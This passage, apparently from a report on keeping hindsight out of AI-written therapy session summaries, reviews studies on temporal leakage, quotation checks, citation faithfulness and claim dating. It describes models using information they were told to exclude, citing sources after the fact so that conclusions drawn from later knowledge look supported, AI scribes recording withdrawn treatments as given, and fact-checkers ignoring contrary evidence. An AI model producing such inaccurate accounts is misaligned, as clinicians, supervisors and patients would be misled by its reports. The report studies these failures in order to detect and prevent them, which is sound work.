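When Bao and colleagues asked for the best predictions in September 2026, agents running on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-astra each used, in all 10 runs, fields that would not yet have been available. Once the instructions set the time of admission as the limit, neither did so in any of 10 runs. Instructions worked better here than in most of the results in the previous section, although choosing fields from a list is easier than keeping later knowledge out of prose. Older models were less reliable under the same limit, and one version of DeepSeek still used such fields in 9 of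 10 runs.

Checking each field's origin also worked better than checking its name against a list of forbidden names. When the researchers renamed the late fields, for example by calling the length of stay a "severity index", detection by name fell from 10 out of 10 runs to none, while the origin check still caught every case. However, the origin check depends on the declared origins being correct, and independent clinicians have not yet reviewed the availability labels.

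Some fields in a therapy file, such as the current medication list, are filled in or updated after the session. Page headers may show the current diagnosis. "Session 1 of 14" reveals how long the treatment lasted, and "reason for ending" reveals how it finished. A clinic could label these fields once for its record system and then remove them from every export.

### Pages that changed after their date

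Web searches show what can happen when documents change but keep an old date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for pages about 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, with the date filter set to the day each question had opened. They retrieved about 100 pages per question through Google and slightly fewer through DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 questions. A language model then rated how much information from after that date each page contained.

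| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page of major leakage | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The last two rows look dramatic partly because one bad page in a hundred is enough to count. The rating model gave the same grade as human raters on only 76.1% of 134 sampled pages, though most disagreements were by one grade.

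El Lahib and colleagues tested whether the leaks mattered by having a model forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. They measured the error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly. In ordinary use, the model would get a mix of clean and leaky pages, so the effect might be smaller.

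The leaks came about in four ways, each with a likely counterpart in a clinic:

| On the web | In a therapy file |
|---|---|
| A missile database from 2017 included launches up to 2023 | The client's standing history gains a phrase after the diagnosis |
| An old article had a sidebar with current headlines | An old note prints with today's medication list |
| A page gave 2020 as its last update but described events of 2023 | An edited note keeps its original date |
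| A timeline up to 2025 mentioned no war, which answered a question about one | A complete list of hospital admissions is empty, which shows that none followed |

The share of pages with later information was about 46% for questions from 2021 and 27% for those from 2025, presumably because older pages had had longer to change. If the same is true of therapy files, a summary written a year after the session needs more care than one written after a month. El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen snapshots with timestamps, although they did not test this. Clinics whose record systems keep old versions have an advantage, because the therapist can export each note as it stood at the cutoff.

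### Memory from later work

Even if every document is dated correctly, later knowledge can get into a summary through anything the software has stored about the client. A chat assistant that keeps notes between conversations may have saved one when the therapist asked about the psychiatrist's letter. A case summary that the software updates after every session causes the same problem if the model receives it with the notes from session 1.

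Zhou and colleagues measured this effect in search systems that use earlier searches to improve later ones. They froze the document collection at a past date and ran each search in two ways, one where the system could use only records of earlier searches and one where it could also use records of later ones. Both versions could use up to 32 records, so only the timing of the recorded searches differed. Across three collections of tables and texts, access to later searches raised the share of relevant items found among the first 100 results by 2.62 to 5.24 percentage points. These tests ran the searches in an artificial order, but the gain was 2.72 points on a set of technical questions in their real order.

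This kind of memory made searches 6.57 to 14.37 points worse than no memory at all, but including later searches in the memory hid between a third and a half of that damage. Someone who tested the system this way might have kept a component that they should have removed. In a simulation of a more useful kind of memory, including later searches made it look better than it was.

These percentages say little about therapy, but two of the findings seem likely to carry over. When related searches came in bursts, a look-ahead of only ten searches was enough to produce a measurable gain. When the order was random, it was not. Neighbouring therapy sessions are closely related, so even one session of look-ahead could matter. The researchers' rule for dating a stored summary is also useful. The summary takes the date of the latest entry that contributed to it:

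a(summary) = the latest a(e) among all entries e that contributed to it

By this rule, a client profile that the software last updated after session 4 counts as session 4 material, even if every sentence in it describes session 1. This is sensible because information from later sessions may have affected which sentences stayed in.

### Briefings and templates

Someone who knows the outcome can also influence a summary by choosing what the model reads. Ghosh (2026), in *Frontier Autolab*, calls this briefing-selection leakage. In the experiment, language models play the staff of a company that has to reinvent itself in nine eras between 1990 and 2040. At the start of each era, the company receives a briefing of facts from before that date. The model that writes the briefing also acts as the judge, so it has just reviewed how the previous era turned out, and its training data covers what happened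 next in most of the eras.

In one run, the briefing for 1990 prominently featured a 1989 proposal from the physics laboratory CERN for a hypertext system, which became the World Wide Web. The proposal existed before 1990, so it would pass every date check, but few people at the time would have seen it as a sign of the future. Ghosh did not measure how much that emphasis affected the company's decisions, and four exploratory runs could not settle the question.

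A therapist who prepares "the relevant extracts from session 1" after reading the psychiatrist's letter is writing this kind of briefing. The safest alternative is to give the model the complete session record. If the record is too long, another model that has seen only R(1) can shorten it.

The template can also introduce later knowledge into the summary. Suppose the therapist adds the question "Were there any signs of elevated mood or reduced need for sleep?" for this client alone. The model could answer truthfully from session 1, but the question would still direct it to the sleep complaint, and even "none noted" would suggest that the therapist should have looked. A clinic can prevent this by settling on one template for all its clients before treatment begins, so that a question about elevated mood appears in every first-session summary and reveals nothing about this client.

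Long templates may cause a different problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave models the same evidence with requests of varying detail. Detailed, checklist-like requests led to better clinical decisions, but also to more claims that the record did not support. A heading for every possible symptom may lead a model to write something under each, even without evidence.

Hindsight can even affect where one stage ends and the next begins. *ClinEnv* (2026), a simulated hospital for testing AI agents, identifies the important decisions in a patient's stay from the records and discharge documents, and ends each stage just before one of them. The agent sees only earlier events, but the division into stages already shows which moments mattered. Dividing therapy by session avoids this problem because the boundaries are calendar dates, whereas dividing it into "before and after the mood symptoms emerged"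 would use hindsight.

### What the constraint costs

Staged writing takes more computing than a single pass through the file. If every session adds the same amount of text and the model rereads the whole permitted record each time, it reads K(K+1)/2 sessions' worth of text for a treatment of K sessions. For 20 sessions that is 210, compared with 20 for a single pass. The therapist also has 20 drafts to check. A therapist who needs only the summary of session 1 can stop after one run, which takes less computing than giving the model the whole file.

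Another drawback is weaker links between sessions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight*, generated counselling dialogues and report that writing each session separately often led to repetitive phrasing and poor continuity. They solved this by having the model write short outlines of all the sessions at once and then expand them one by one. That works for training dialogues, but it breaks the constraint because the model outlines the first session while also setting the goals of the last.

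One could restore continuity by giving the model its own earlier summaries at each stage, which the constraint allows because they contain no later information. But *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* suggests that doing so can make the assessments worse. At several points during the first day of intensive care, the researchers asked a model to estimate a patient's ventilation risk, once with the current evidence alone and once with the model's previous assessment added. Adding the previous assessment made the estimate less accurate in 46.2% of cases and more accurate in 30.3%. The average error also rose in all eight models tested, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points.

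The main model was barely better than chance at this task, so these figures may not apply to a model that is good at it. The experiment with supplied priors, described earlier, is more worrying. Raising the prior from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 points. Strong evidence that a patient was getting worse raised the estimated risk by 45.2 points on average, while equally strong evidence of improvement lowered it by only 25.6. Part of this difference arose because some estimates had little room to fall, but some difference remained after the researchers corrected for that. In therapy, a model that had once recorded a high suicide risk might be slow to lower it as the client recovered.

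The two instructions from the previous section each reduced the old assessment's influence by less than 1.5 points, and neither improved accuracy. The researchers then tried accepting a revised estimate only when the patient's breathing measurements had clearly moved in the same direction. Among the revisions that changed accuracy, the share that made it worse fell from 60.4% to 46.9%. But the rule accepted so few revisions that the old assessment was used for only 5.6% of the estimates, and on average these were still no more accurate than estimates made without it.

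It therefore seems best to have the model assess each session afresh from the permitted record, without its own earlier assessments. Homework, agreed goals and the therapist's earlier judgements, such as a note to consider a referral, can carry over because they are in the record. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* distinguishes information that arrived too late from a clinician's judgement that was already in the record. A prediction model that relies on such a judgement may only be repeating it, but a session summary is supposed to report what the clinician thought.

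### Two documents

Supervisors often need hindsight. To help the therapist recognise hypomania sooner next time, they have to look back at session 1 with the diagnosis in mind. The locked summary can't help with this because it records the sleep complaint as unexplained. If it is the only document, somebody will eventually be tempted to revise it to reflect the diagnosis.

The remedy is to keep the locked summary and write a separate retrospective review, with its own date and a clear label. The model receives the whole file and all the locked summaries, and may comment on the summaries but not change them. In the invented case, the review could read: "This review was written after session 4. Given the diagnosis, the poor sleep reported in session 1 may have been an early sign of hypomania. The record of session 1 contains no report of raised energy or mood. The partner later described a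 restless week before that session, so a question about recent periods of high energy might have revealed it."

The last sentence is useful for supervision but does not belong in the summary of session 1. It also doesn't establish whether the therapist should have asked. To answer that, the supervisor needs to know what a competent therapist would ask any client who slept badly, whatever the outcome.

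The order of reading probably also matters. Following the forensic rule, a supervisor would read the locked summary and write down what they think of the plan before opening the review. Many supervisors will already know how the case turned out, especially after a complaint, and separate documents cannot undo that. In a serious case, the clinic could ask a colleague who doesn't know the outcome to judge the plan from the locked summary alone.

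A locked summary sometimes turns out to contain hindsight, for example because the standing history changed before the therapist exported it. Deleting the sentence is not enough, since the same phrase may have influenced what else the summary says. Zhou and colleagues recommend rebuilding from the original log in such cases. For the therapist, this means correcting the permitted record, rerunning session 1, and repeating any later stage that used the faulty text. The old version should stay on file with a note of what was wrong, because a supervisor may already have relied on it.

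## Requiring a quotation for every claim

A model that has read only session 1 can still invent a symptom or read too much into a remark. Requiring an exact quotation from the session record for each claim in the summary helps expose both errors, because a therapist or supervisor can compare the claim with its evidence without searching the file. A therapist can combine this rule with staged writing or apply it to a draft that a model wrote from the whole file, although it gives much weaker protection in the second case.

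### From draft to checked summary

The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the draft into claims. "She slept badly because of trouble at work" contains two, one about her sleep and one about its cause.
2. Attach to each claim the exact words that support it, with the session number, the speaker and the position in the transcript or note.
3. Run the verbatim check, in which a program looks for those words at that position.
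4. Reject any quotation from a source that became available after the session cutoff.
5. Run the support check, in which a person or a second model judges whether the quotation establishes the whole claim.
6. Delete a claim that fails, cut it back to what its quotation supports, or mark it for the therapist to settle.

The position matters because clients repeat themselves. "I can't sleep" may occur in sessions 1 and 4, and a program that searches the whole file could match the wrong one. The speaker matters because a therapist's question, such as "Have you had more energy than usual?", contains words that the AI could wrongly attribute to the client.

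The program also needs rules for small differences in wording. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well models back up medical answers with quotations, and accepted three kinds of match:

| Match | What the rule allows |
|---|---|
| Exact | No difference in any character |
| Normalised | Differences in capital letters, spacing, the style of quotation marks and dashes, and layout marks such as bullets |
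| Elided | An ellipsis, if the pieces around it occur in the source in the same order. The program ignores pieces shorter than ten characters, and at least two longer ones must remain |

These rules still require commas and full stops to match. That may be too strict for a therapy transcript, where a typist or speech recognition software adds the punctuation. But "No, more than usual" and "No more than usual" mean opposite things, so a person should check any quotation that matches only when the program ignores punctuation.

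Ellipses are riskier in therapy than in medical reference texts. Suppose a client says, "I used to stay up all night painting. Now I lie there and can't switch off." The quotation "stay up all night … can't switch off" passes a rule that allows ellipses, but it describes someone quite different. A short quotation can mislead even without an ellipsis. For example, "thoughts of hurting myself" exactly matches part of "I haven't had any thoughts of hurting myself". A clinic would do better to ban ellipses and require whole sentences, plus the therapist's question when the client answers in only a word or two.

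### Fourteen models and four guidelines

Zhang and colleagues built their test on four clinical guidelines, three from the American Heart Association and one from the American Diabetes Association. A language model wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, 222 in all. One was about a fact, one described a patient, and one was about how to discuss the matter with a patient. Fourteen models from six companies then answered each question in two or three sentences. All received the same guideline sections and had to attach a short, exact quotation to every claim.

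The researchers counted how many claims passed a series of checks: whether the claim had a quotation, whether the quotation appeared in the cited section, whether it supported at least part of the claim, and whether it supported all of it. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the fourteen models, judged support and was given only the question, the claim and the quotation. When a quotation left part of a claim unsupported, the same model searched the guideline sections for words to support the rest.

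The table gives the results as percentages of each model's claims. The last column comes from a separate run, in which the instruction asked for a passage that supports every point of the claim rather than for a short passage.

| Model | Quotation found in the source | Full support | Full support after the search | Full support with the stricter instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 | 88.6 |
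| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 99.8 | 66.8 | 90.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.5 | 60.3 | 92.6 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.9 | 59.2 | 91.2 | 68.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.5 | 36.4 | 86.0 | 46.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 90.2 | 36.3 | 81.6 | 47.7 |
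| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 | 45.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 | 30.9 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 55.2 | 21.1 | 43.3 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 | 8.3 |

Most models could copy accurately, but only four fully supported more than 70% of their claims without the search, with rates of 72% to 78%. Claude Opus 5 is the clearest example of a model that quoted accurately but often without full support. Of every 100 claims it made, 2 had no quotation and 98 had one that occurred in the guideline. Those quotations fully supported 37 claims and partly supported the other 61. The search found the missing words for 48 of the 61, raising the number of fully supported claims to 85. Most of the remaining 13 overstated what the quotation said, usually by turning a cautious recommendation into a firm one, which the search did not cover.

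If a clinic had checked only that the quotations were verbatim, it would have passed all 98 claims, although 61 went beyond their quotations. Deleting every claim that its quotation didn't fully support would have removed 63, most of which had good evidence elsewhere in the guideline. In a typical case, Opus advised a pregnant woman to take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week, but the passage it quoted recommended aspirin without mentioning the week. It makes sense to look for a better quotation or narrow the claim before deleting it.

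Shorter claims would also help. Zhang and colleagues treated each sentence as one claim, and Opus wrote long sentences. Among claims with a quotation, Opus fully supported 59.3% of those under 25 words but only 28.1% of those with 35 words or more. Splitting a draft into single statements, as the first step of the procedure requires, should narrow the gap between Opus and GPT-5.4, but probably wouldn't close it, since GPT-5.4 did better at every length.

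The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. When the researchers repeated the test twice, Opus fully supported 43.4% and 43.2% of its claims, so the main result of 37.1% was the lowest of the three. The judge agreed with one researcher on 91% of 70 cases and with another on 89%, but another model, Grok 4.3, was stricter. It found full support for 29.6% of the Opus claims that had a quotation, compared with 37.8% from the original judge. The figures after the search are probably generous, because the model that found the extra words also judged them to be enough, and the only other check was whether the words appeared in the guideline.

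### Guidelines are not session transcripts

Guideline committees write each recommendation to make sense on its own, whereas a therapy client may take several turns to say one thing, start again halfway through, and refer to "that business with her" without naming anyone. Zhang and colleagues also took each question from a passage that answered it, and they describe their test as close to the best case for the models. Session summaries might be easier in one respect, because many of their claims only report what somebody said. Nobody has run the same series of checks on therapy transcripts.

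The nearest evidence comes from education. Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, had models extract parents' concerns from ten invented interviews, with a quotation for each concern. DeepSeek V3.2 copied 95.0% of its quotations exactly, but GPT-5.4 copied only 46.9%, or 59.4% when the check ignored punctuation. In the guideline test, 97.4% of GPT-5.4's quotations had matched. The difference is most likely due to the instructions, since Chen and Ou asked for concerns in the parent's own words but did not tell the models to copy exactly. Some models seem to tidy up speech unless told not to. Training on 582 examples raised a small model's share of exact quotations from 25% to 81%. That model can run offline, which matters to clinics that can't send transcripts to an outside company.

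### Links instead of copied words

A model cannot misquote a source if it only has to give the source's number. *LCDS* (Yuan, Rui and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts hospital discharge summaries and cites the medical record in this way. The system first narrows the input using a table of which parts of the record doctors usually draw on for each part of the summary. The researchers built this table from 500 records with summaries by doctors. A language model then writes the draft under rules that medical experts helped to define for each department. Next, the system splits the draft and the record into sentences and numbers those in the record. GPT-4o lists the numbers of the record sentences that support each sentence of the draft. A doctor can click on a sentence in the draft to highlight the matching part of the record, and can correct the draft.

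Yuan and colleagues tested the system on 150 records, ten from each of 15 departments. Medical experts scored the drafts out of 100 for accuracy, completeness, adherence to standards and practical use. GPT-4o scored 31.4 with a prompt to reason step by step and 52.6 within LCDS, while a smaller model trained on medical records scored 79.5 within LCDS. These scores are for whole drafts and don't measure how often the links were right. The improvement may come entirely from the narrower input and the writing rules.

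For a session summary, the same design would need a date beside each numbered sentence, so that the program could reject any sentence dated after the cutoff. Discharge summaries don't need this, because their authors are supposed to know how the stay ended. Each link also has to lead to a short passage, because a therapist sent to a whole page of transcript still has to find the evidence, and may well not bother.

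### A session 1 quotation for a session 4 conclusion

Suppose the therapist has a model draft the session 1 summary from the whole file and then add quotations. The draft includes the sentence "Early signs of hypomania were evident", and the best support for it is in the psychiatrist's letter, which the program rejects because of its date. When the therapist asks for something earlier, the model supplies "I just can't switch off". These words are in the session 1 transcript, so they pass both the verbatim check and the date check. But the interpretation of them as hypomania still comes from session 4, and the quotation now makes the sentence look better supported.

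That leaves the support check, which the sentence should fail because the client's five words include nothing about raised mood or energy. The instructions that Zhang and colleagues gave their judge would suit this case well. The judge had to treat the quotation as the only evidence, use no outside knowledge, and choose the less favourable verdict if it could not decide. It could read the question only for context. Likewise, whoever checks the session 1 summary should not see the psychiatrist's letter, or a request that mentions bipolar disorder, because the remark about switching off could then look like a symptom to the checker too.

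Researchers call it post-rationalisation when a model generates an answer first and then finds a source to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) reported it in a model built to cite documents, and suggested it was common. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured it more carefully. Their models answered questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four words of an answer into a passage the model had not cited, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. After the change, it cited the plot of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available.

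For the main model, citations moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three related models, trained to search for correct answers, did no better. All four were small, so the rates may be lower for the models that a clinic would use today. But the experiment shows that a few matching words can be enough for a model to cite a passage, and searching for early quotations to fit a finished draft encourages this. The search that raised Opus from 37.1% to 85.1% has the same weakness, because it shows that the source contains support but not that the model relied on it.

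One remedy is to collect the quotations before making the judgement. Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, tested both orders on transcripts of real hour-long therapy sessions. Three models judged whether the therapist had followed the treatment manual on 60 points, and the researchers compared the results with supervisors' ratings of 30 sessions. When the models judged six points at a time, finding the evidence first raised accuracy from 0.67 to 0.72 for one model and from 0.58 to 0.67 for another (0.5 is chance). For the smallest model, accuracy went from 0.62 to 0.61.

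Copying out quotations before writing claims doesn't prevent hindsight by itself, because a model that has read the psychiatrist's letter can still pick the early remarks that fit the diagnosis. It is safer to give the model only the record permitted for session 1, have it copy out passages, and then have it write each claim from those passages.

*From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) describes another approach, which doesn't depend on the model's own account of its sources. It uses the model's attention mechanism to trace each part of a summary to source sentences. On summaries of clinical conversations, this method scored 88 to 94 out of 100 for finding the right sentences. Asking the models for their own citations mostly produced scores in the low 30s, barely better than guessing. If such a tool traced the hypomania sentence to the psychiatrist's letter, it would show where the model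 got the claim, which a quotation can't show. Nobody has tested the method for this purpose, and it requires access to the model's internal values.

### Selective quotation

A quotation can be exact and come from the right session but still mislead. Suppose the client had also said in session 1 that she felt worn out all day, which counts against hypomania. A checker who sees only "I just can't switch off" can't know this.

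*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a medical example from a test of three commercial AI scribes, products that draft notes from recorded consultations. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a treatment and then explicitly withdrew it, but two of the products recorded it as care the patient had received. The proposal was in the transcript, so a quotation of it would have passed the verbatim check. The checker therefore needs the rest of the session as well as the quotation.

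Even then, a model may ignore the evidence on one side. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave AI fact-checkers 150 public claims that a standard dataset labels as having evidence on both sides. Xu let the models answer "conflicting" and told them not to pick a side in such cases. A panel of three models still picked one for 18.7% of the claims, and four models working alone did so for 21.3% to 48.0%. When Xu asked separately whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the models recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong. This suggests that, before giving a verdict, the support checker should list any remarks in the session that count against the claim.

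The quoting requirement does even less about facts the summary leaves out, such as the client's quarrel with her sister, because an omitted fact leaves no claim to check. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox and colleagues had AI judges compare sound clinical notes with versions containing one error. The judges scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of cases when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note worked better, but still flagged at most 37% of the notes with an omission.

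### Claims about absence

"No risk was disclosed" is a common line in session notes, and no quotation can establish it. It could describe a session where the therapist asked about self-harm and the client said no, or one where nobody raised the subject. A supervisor would judge the two very differently, especially if the client later came to harm.

If the therapist asked about thoughts of self-harm, the summary can quote the question and the answer, and claim only that the client denied such thoughts. If nobody asked, the accurate statement is "The transcript of session 1 contains no question about self-harm." The evidence for that statement is the whole transcript, so somebody has to read all of it. A search for "suicide" or "hurt myself" is not enough, because clients often speak indirectly, for instance by saying that everyone would be better off without them. The reader should list every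 remark that might bear on risk and consider each one. The reader then answers several definite questions instead of one vague question about absence, as in the better method of Fox and colleagues.

A missing transcript changes the claim again. A brief note that doesn't mention risk shows only that the therapist recorded nothing about it.

### Tone, silence and transcription errors

Transcripts leave out much of what a therapist notices. Pillai and colleagues had only transcripts, and suggest that the loss of tone, pace and emotion may partly explain why their models agreed less well with the supervisors than the supervisors did with each other. In the invented case, pace matters because fast speech that is hard to interrupt is a recognised sign of hypomania, and a transcript would show the same words, "I just can't switch off", whether the client said them in a rush or after a long silence.

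If the therapist wrote "spoke quickly" in that day's note, the summary can quote and cite the note. If the therapist remembers the fast speech only after reading the psychiatrist's letter, the memory belongs in a dated addendum, even if it is accurate.

The summary must also distinguish what the clinician observed from what the patient reported. Fox and colleagues found that some scribes presented patients' statements as physical examination findings, even for telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they could not examine the patient, but the note contained an examination section that described the rash. A quotation from the patient would pass the verbatim check here, so the support check must also establish who made the observation. In therapy, "the client was restless" and "the client said she felt restless" need different evidence.

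The verbatim check compares a quotation with the transcript, not with what the client said. If the software transcribes "I can't sleep" as "I can sleep", the wrong words will pass as an exact match. Removing names to protect privacy can also lose information, for example if two people both become "[name]". Therapists who keep recordings can listen again to the few quotations that matter most, such as those about risk, medication or refusing treatment.

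### Separating observation from inference

Strictly requiring a quotation for every claim would remove most of what makes a clinical summary useful. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* that doctors' own discharge summaries contain facts with no identifiable support in earlier notes. Some of these may be the doctor's synthesis of the case or plans for further care. A session summary also needs an assessment, and few clients state one in a sentence that the therapist can quote.

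One answer is to relax the support check. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), a study from the medical software company Augnito, used a language model to check AI-written notes for 100 consultations. When the model accepted only what the transcript stated, it flagged 35.2% of claims as unfounded. When it also accepted paraphrases and inferences that a trained clinician would reasonably draw, it flagged 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human reviewers flagged. Augnito has an interest in the lower figure, but the strict check clearly rejected many claims that clinicians accept.

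For a session summary, the looser check would allow too many inferences. One of its approved examples is an inference from burning stomach pain and antacid use to "likely" peptic ulcer disease. A checker with that standard might also accept an inference from sleeplessness to possible hypomania, and nothing would show the reader that it was an inference. What a checker accepts also depends heavily on its instructions. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues had models review the same 1,295 suspected errors under two sets of instructions. The models confirmed 9.3% under the strict set and 79.0% under the lenient one.

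A better approach is to keep the inferences but label them. *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (2026) does this when preparing profiles of simulated clients. The model first lists exact quotations and numbers them. It then marks each element of the profile as explicit, inferred or missing, and cites the supporting quotations by number. Under the instructions, the model must not invent a diagnosis or a life event to fill a gap, or treat several quotations about the same episode as independent evidence. The second rule is useful when a client mentions the same bad night three times.

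Applied to session 1, the scheme could produce these entries:

| Entry | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The client slept badly and could not switch off | Explicit | Her words in the transcript |
| The therapist suggested a sleep diary | Explicit | The therapist's words in the transcript |
| Trouble at work may have kept her awake | Inferred by the model | Her remarks about sleep and about work |
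| The therapist's explanation for the poor sleep | Missing | Nothing in the session 1 record |

Labelling a claim "inferred" doesn't show when somebody learned enough to infer it. "Possible hypomania (inferred)", with the remark about switching off as evidence, would be correctly labelled but would still depend on the psychiatrist's letter if the model had read it. The label should therefore also include who drew the inference and which records they had. The evidence for a therapist's inference is a note from the time, while a model drawing the inference should have received only the session 1 record.

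## Checking a finished summary for hindsight

A supervisor may receive a session 1 summary with no quotations, no labels and no list of what the model had in its context. Rerunning the case in stages would produce a better summary, but it wouldn't show whether the existing one, which an insurer or a court may already have read, contains hindsight. The supervisor has to check the text for that. Dating each claim catches later facts that the summary states outright, but the supervisor also needs a second summary for comparison to catch details whose selection was slanted by hindsight.

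### Dating the claims

In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang and colleagues describe an audit of the reasoning behind forecasts, and most of it carries over to a session summary. A model splits the text into claims and puts each one into one of nine categories, which fall into three groups:

| Treatment | Categories | Possible examples in a session 1 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Safe without a date check | Timeless definitions, stable attributes | What hypomania means, the client's date of birth |
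| Needs a date check | Conditions at a given time, measurements, comparisons, events, publications | Poor sleep, a questionnaire score, the restless week |
| Late without a date check | The outcome, its consequences | The bipolar diagnosis, a prescription that followed it |

A claim that fits several categories goes into the one most likely to contain later information. For claims that need a date, a second model checks whether the date given in the text is plausible, and a web search resolves doubtful cases. A vague date is set to the last day of the period, so "2023" becomes 31 December 2023. In a clinic, the search would cover the client's file, and the claim would be dated to when the earliest entry supporting it became available.

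An example from Zhang and colleagues shows why the search matters. The question was whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla, with a cutoff of 1 September 2018. The forecasting model had dated three claims about his settlement with the regulator to late August, but the search dated them to 29 September, after the cutoff.

In the same example, the classifier wrongly put three dated events, including the tweet itself, in the category for timeless definitions, so nobody checked their dates, which happened to be early enough. In therapy, "stable attributes" would also be a risky category to skip, because someone may have reworded the client's standing history after the diagnosis. A diagnosis isn't always later information either, since a referral letter could have mentioned it before session 1. The shortcuts let Zhang and colleagues skip the search for 30% to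 50% of claims, but a session summary is short enough for a reviewer to check every claim.

### Two late claims out of twenty

The simple leakage rate counts every late claim equally. To weight claims by their influence, Zhang and colleagues use the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member of a group contributes to a joint result. Let v(S) be how far a prediction moves from its starting point when a reader sees only the claims in the set S. With n claims in all, the weight of claim i is

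φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out claim i. This is the average change that the claim makes when the claims arrive in random order. With ℓᵢ = 1 for a late claim and 0 for any other, the weighted leakage rate is

Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

Suppose a session 1 summary contains 20 claims, and two are late: "Early signs of hypomania were evident" and "She had recently had a week of little sleep and high energy". The simple rate is 10%. A reader who has seen none of the claims puts the chance of bipolar disorder at 5%. The hypomania claim alone would add 50 percentage points and the restless week alone 30, but together they add only 60 because they overlap. The hypomania claim therefore adds 50 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, an average of 40. The restless week adds 30 or 10, an average of 20. Of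 the other claims, poor sleep adds 10 points, trouble at work takes away 5 by offering another explanation, and the remaining 16 change nothing. The reader ends at 70%, and the weighted leakage rate is

(40 + 20) / (40 + 20 + 10 + 5) = 80%

Weighting can also lower the rate. In the Musk example, four of the seven claims leaked (57%), but they carried 46.2% of the weight.

An exact calculation for 20 claims would require over a million combinations, so Zhang and colleagues sample at most 1,200. A supervisor could get a rough answer by deleting the late claims and asking a colleague who doesn't know the case what diagnosis they now expect. The supervisor should delete the claims together, because removing only the hypomania claim would lower the estimate by 30 points and removing only the restless week by 10, but removing both would lower it by 60.

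The weights depend on which conclusion the supervisor cares about. A late claim that barely affects the diagnosis, such as "the therapist did not ask about periods of high energy", could decide whether the therapist looks careless. A summary has several conclusions, whereas a forecast has one, and Zhang and colleagues leave open-ended text to future work. A sensible approach would be to report the simple rate alongside a weighted rate for each conclusion that matters.

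Leaks tend to occur in the claims that most affect the conclusion. When a model was instructed to respect the date while predicting basketball players' salaries, leaked claims carried 58.5% of the weight on average, and the most influential claim was a leak in 70.8% of cases. A reviewer with little time should start with the claims the assessment most depends on.

### Checking, rewriting and checking again

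TimeSPEC, from the same paper, uses the claim check to repair a text. It has five steps:

1. A model searches the web for pages dated before the cutoff and drafts a prediction with its reasons.
2. A supervising model splits the reasons into claims and separates the valid ones from the late ones.
3. If any claim is late, the first model searches again with different queries and writes a new version.
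4. The supervising model checks that version in the same way.
5. A final call writes the answer from the task and the approved claims alone.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full cycle with versions that lacked the search, the check or both. They used 1,942 questions whose answers the models could have learned in training. Each cell gives the weighted leakage rate, then accuracy (100 minus the average squared error), both in per cent.

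| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 5.2 / 80.5 | 2.7 / 86.8 | 1.0 / 83.9 |
| Check, no search | 1.6 / 79.9 | 1.7 / 86.8 | 0.8 / 84.0 |
| Search, no check | 13.1 / 85.4 | 8.9 / 87.8 | 4.7 / 84.2 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8 / 83.9 | 1.0 / 87.4 | 0.8 / 83.9 |

The 827 questions that resolved after the models' training are closer to the therapist's situation, because any real leak had to come from a document. On these questions, TimeSPEC cut the leakage rate by about four fifths, from between 16.7% and 18.5% when searching without the check to between 2.7% and 4.2%. The true reduction may be smaller, because the leakage measure uses the same claim categories and much the same date check as TimeSPEC, so it may miss some of the same leaks.

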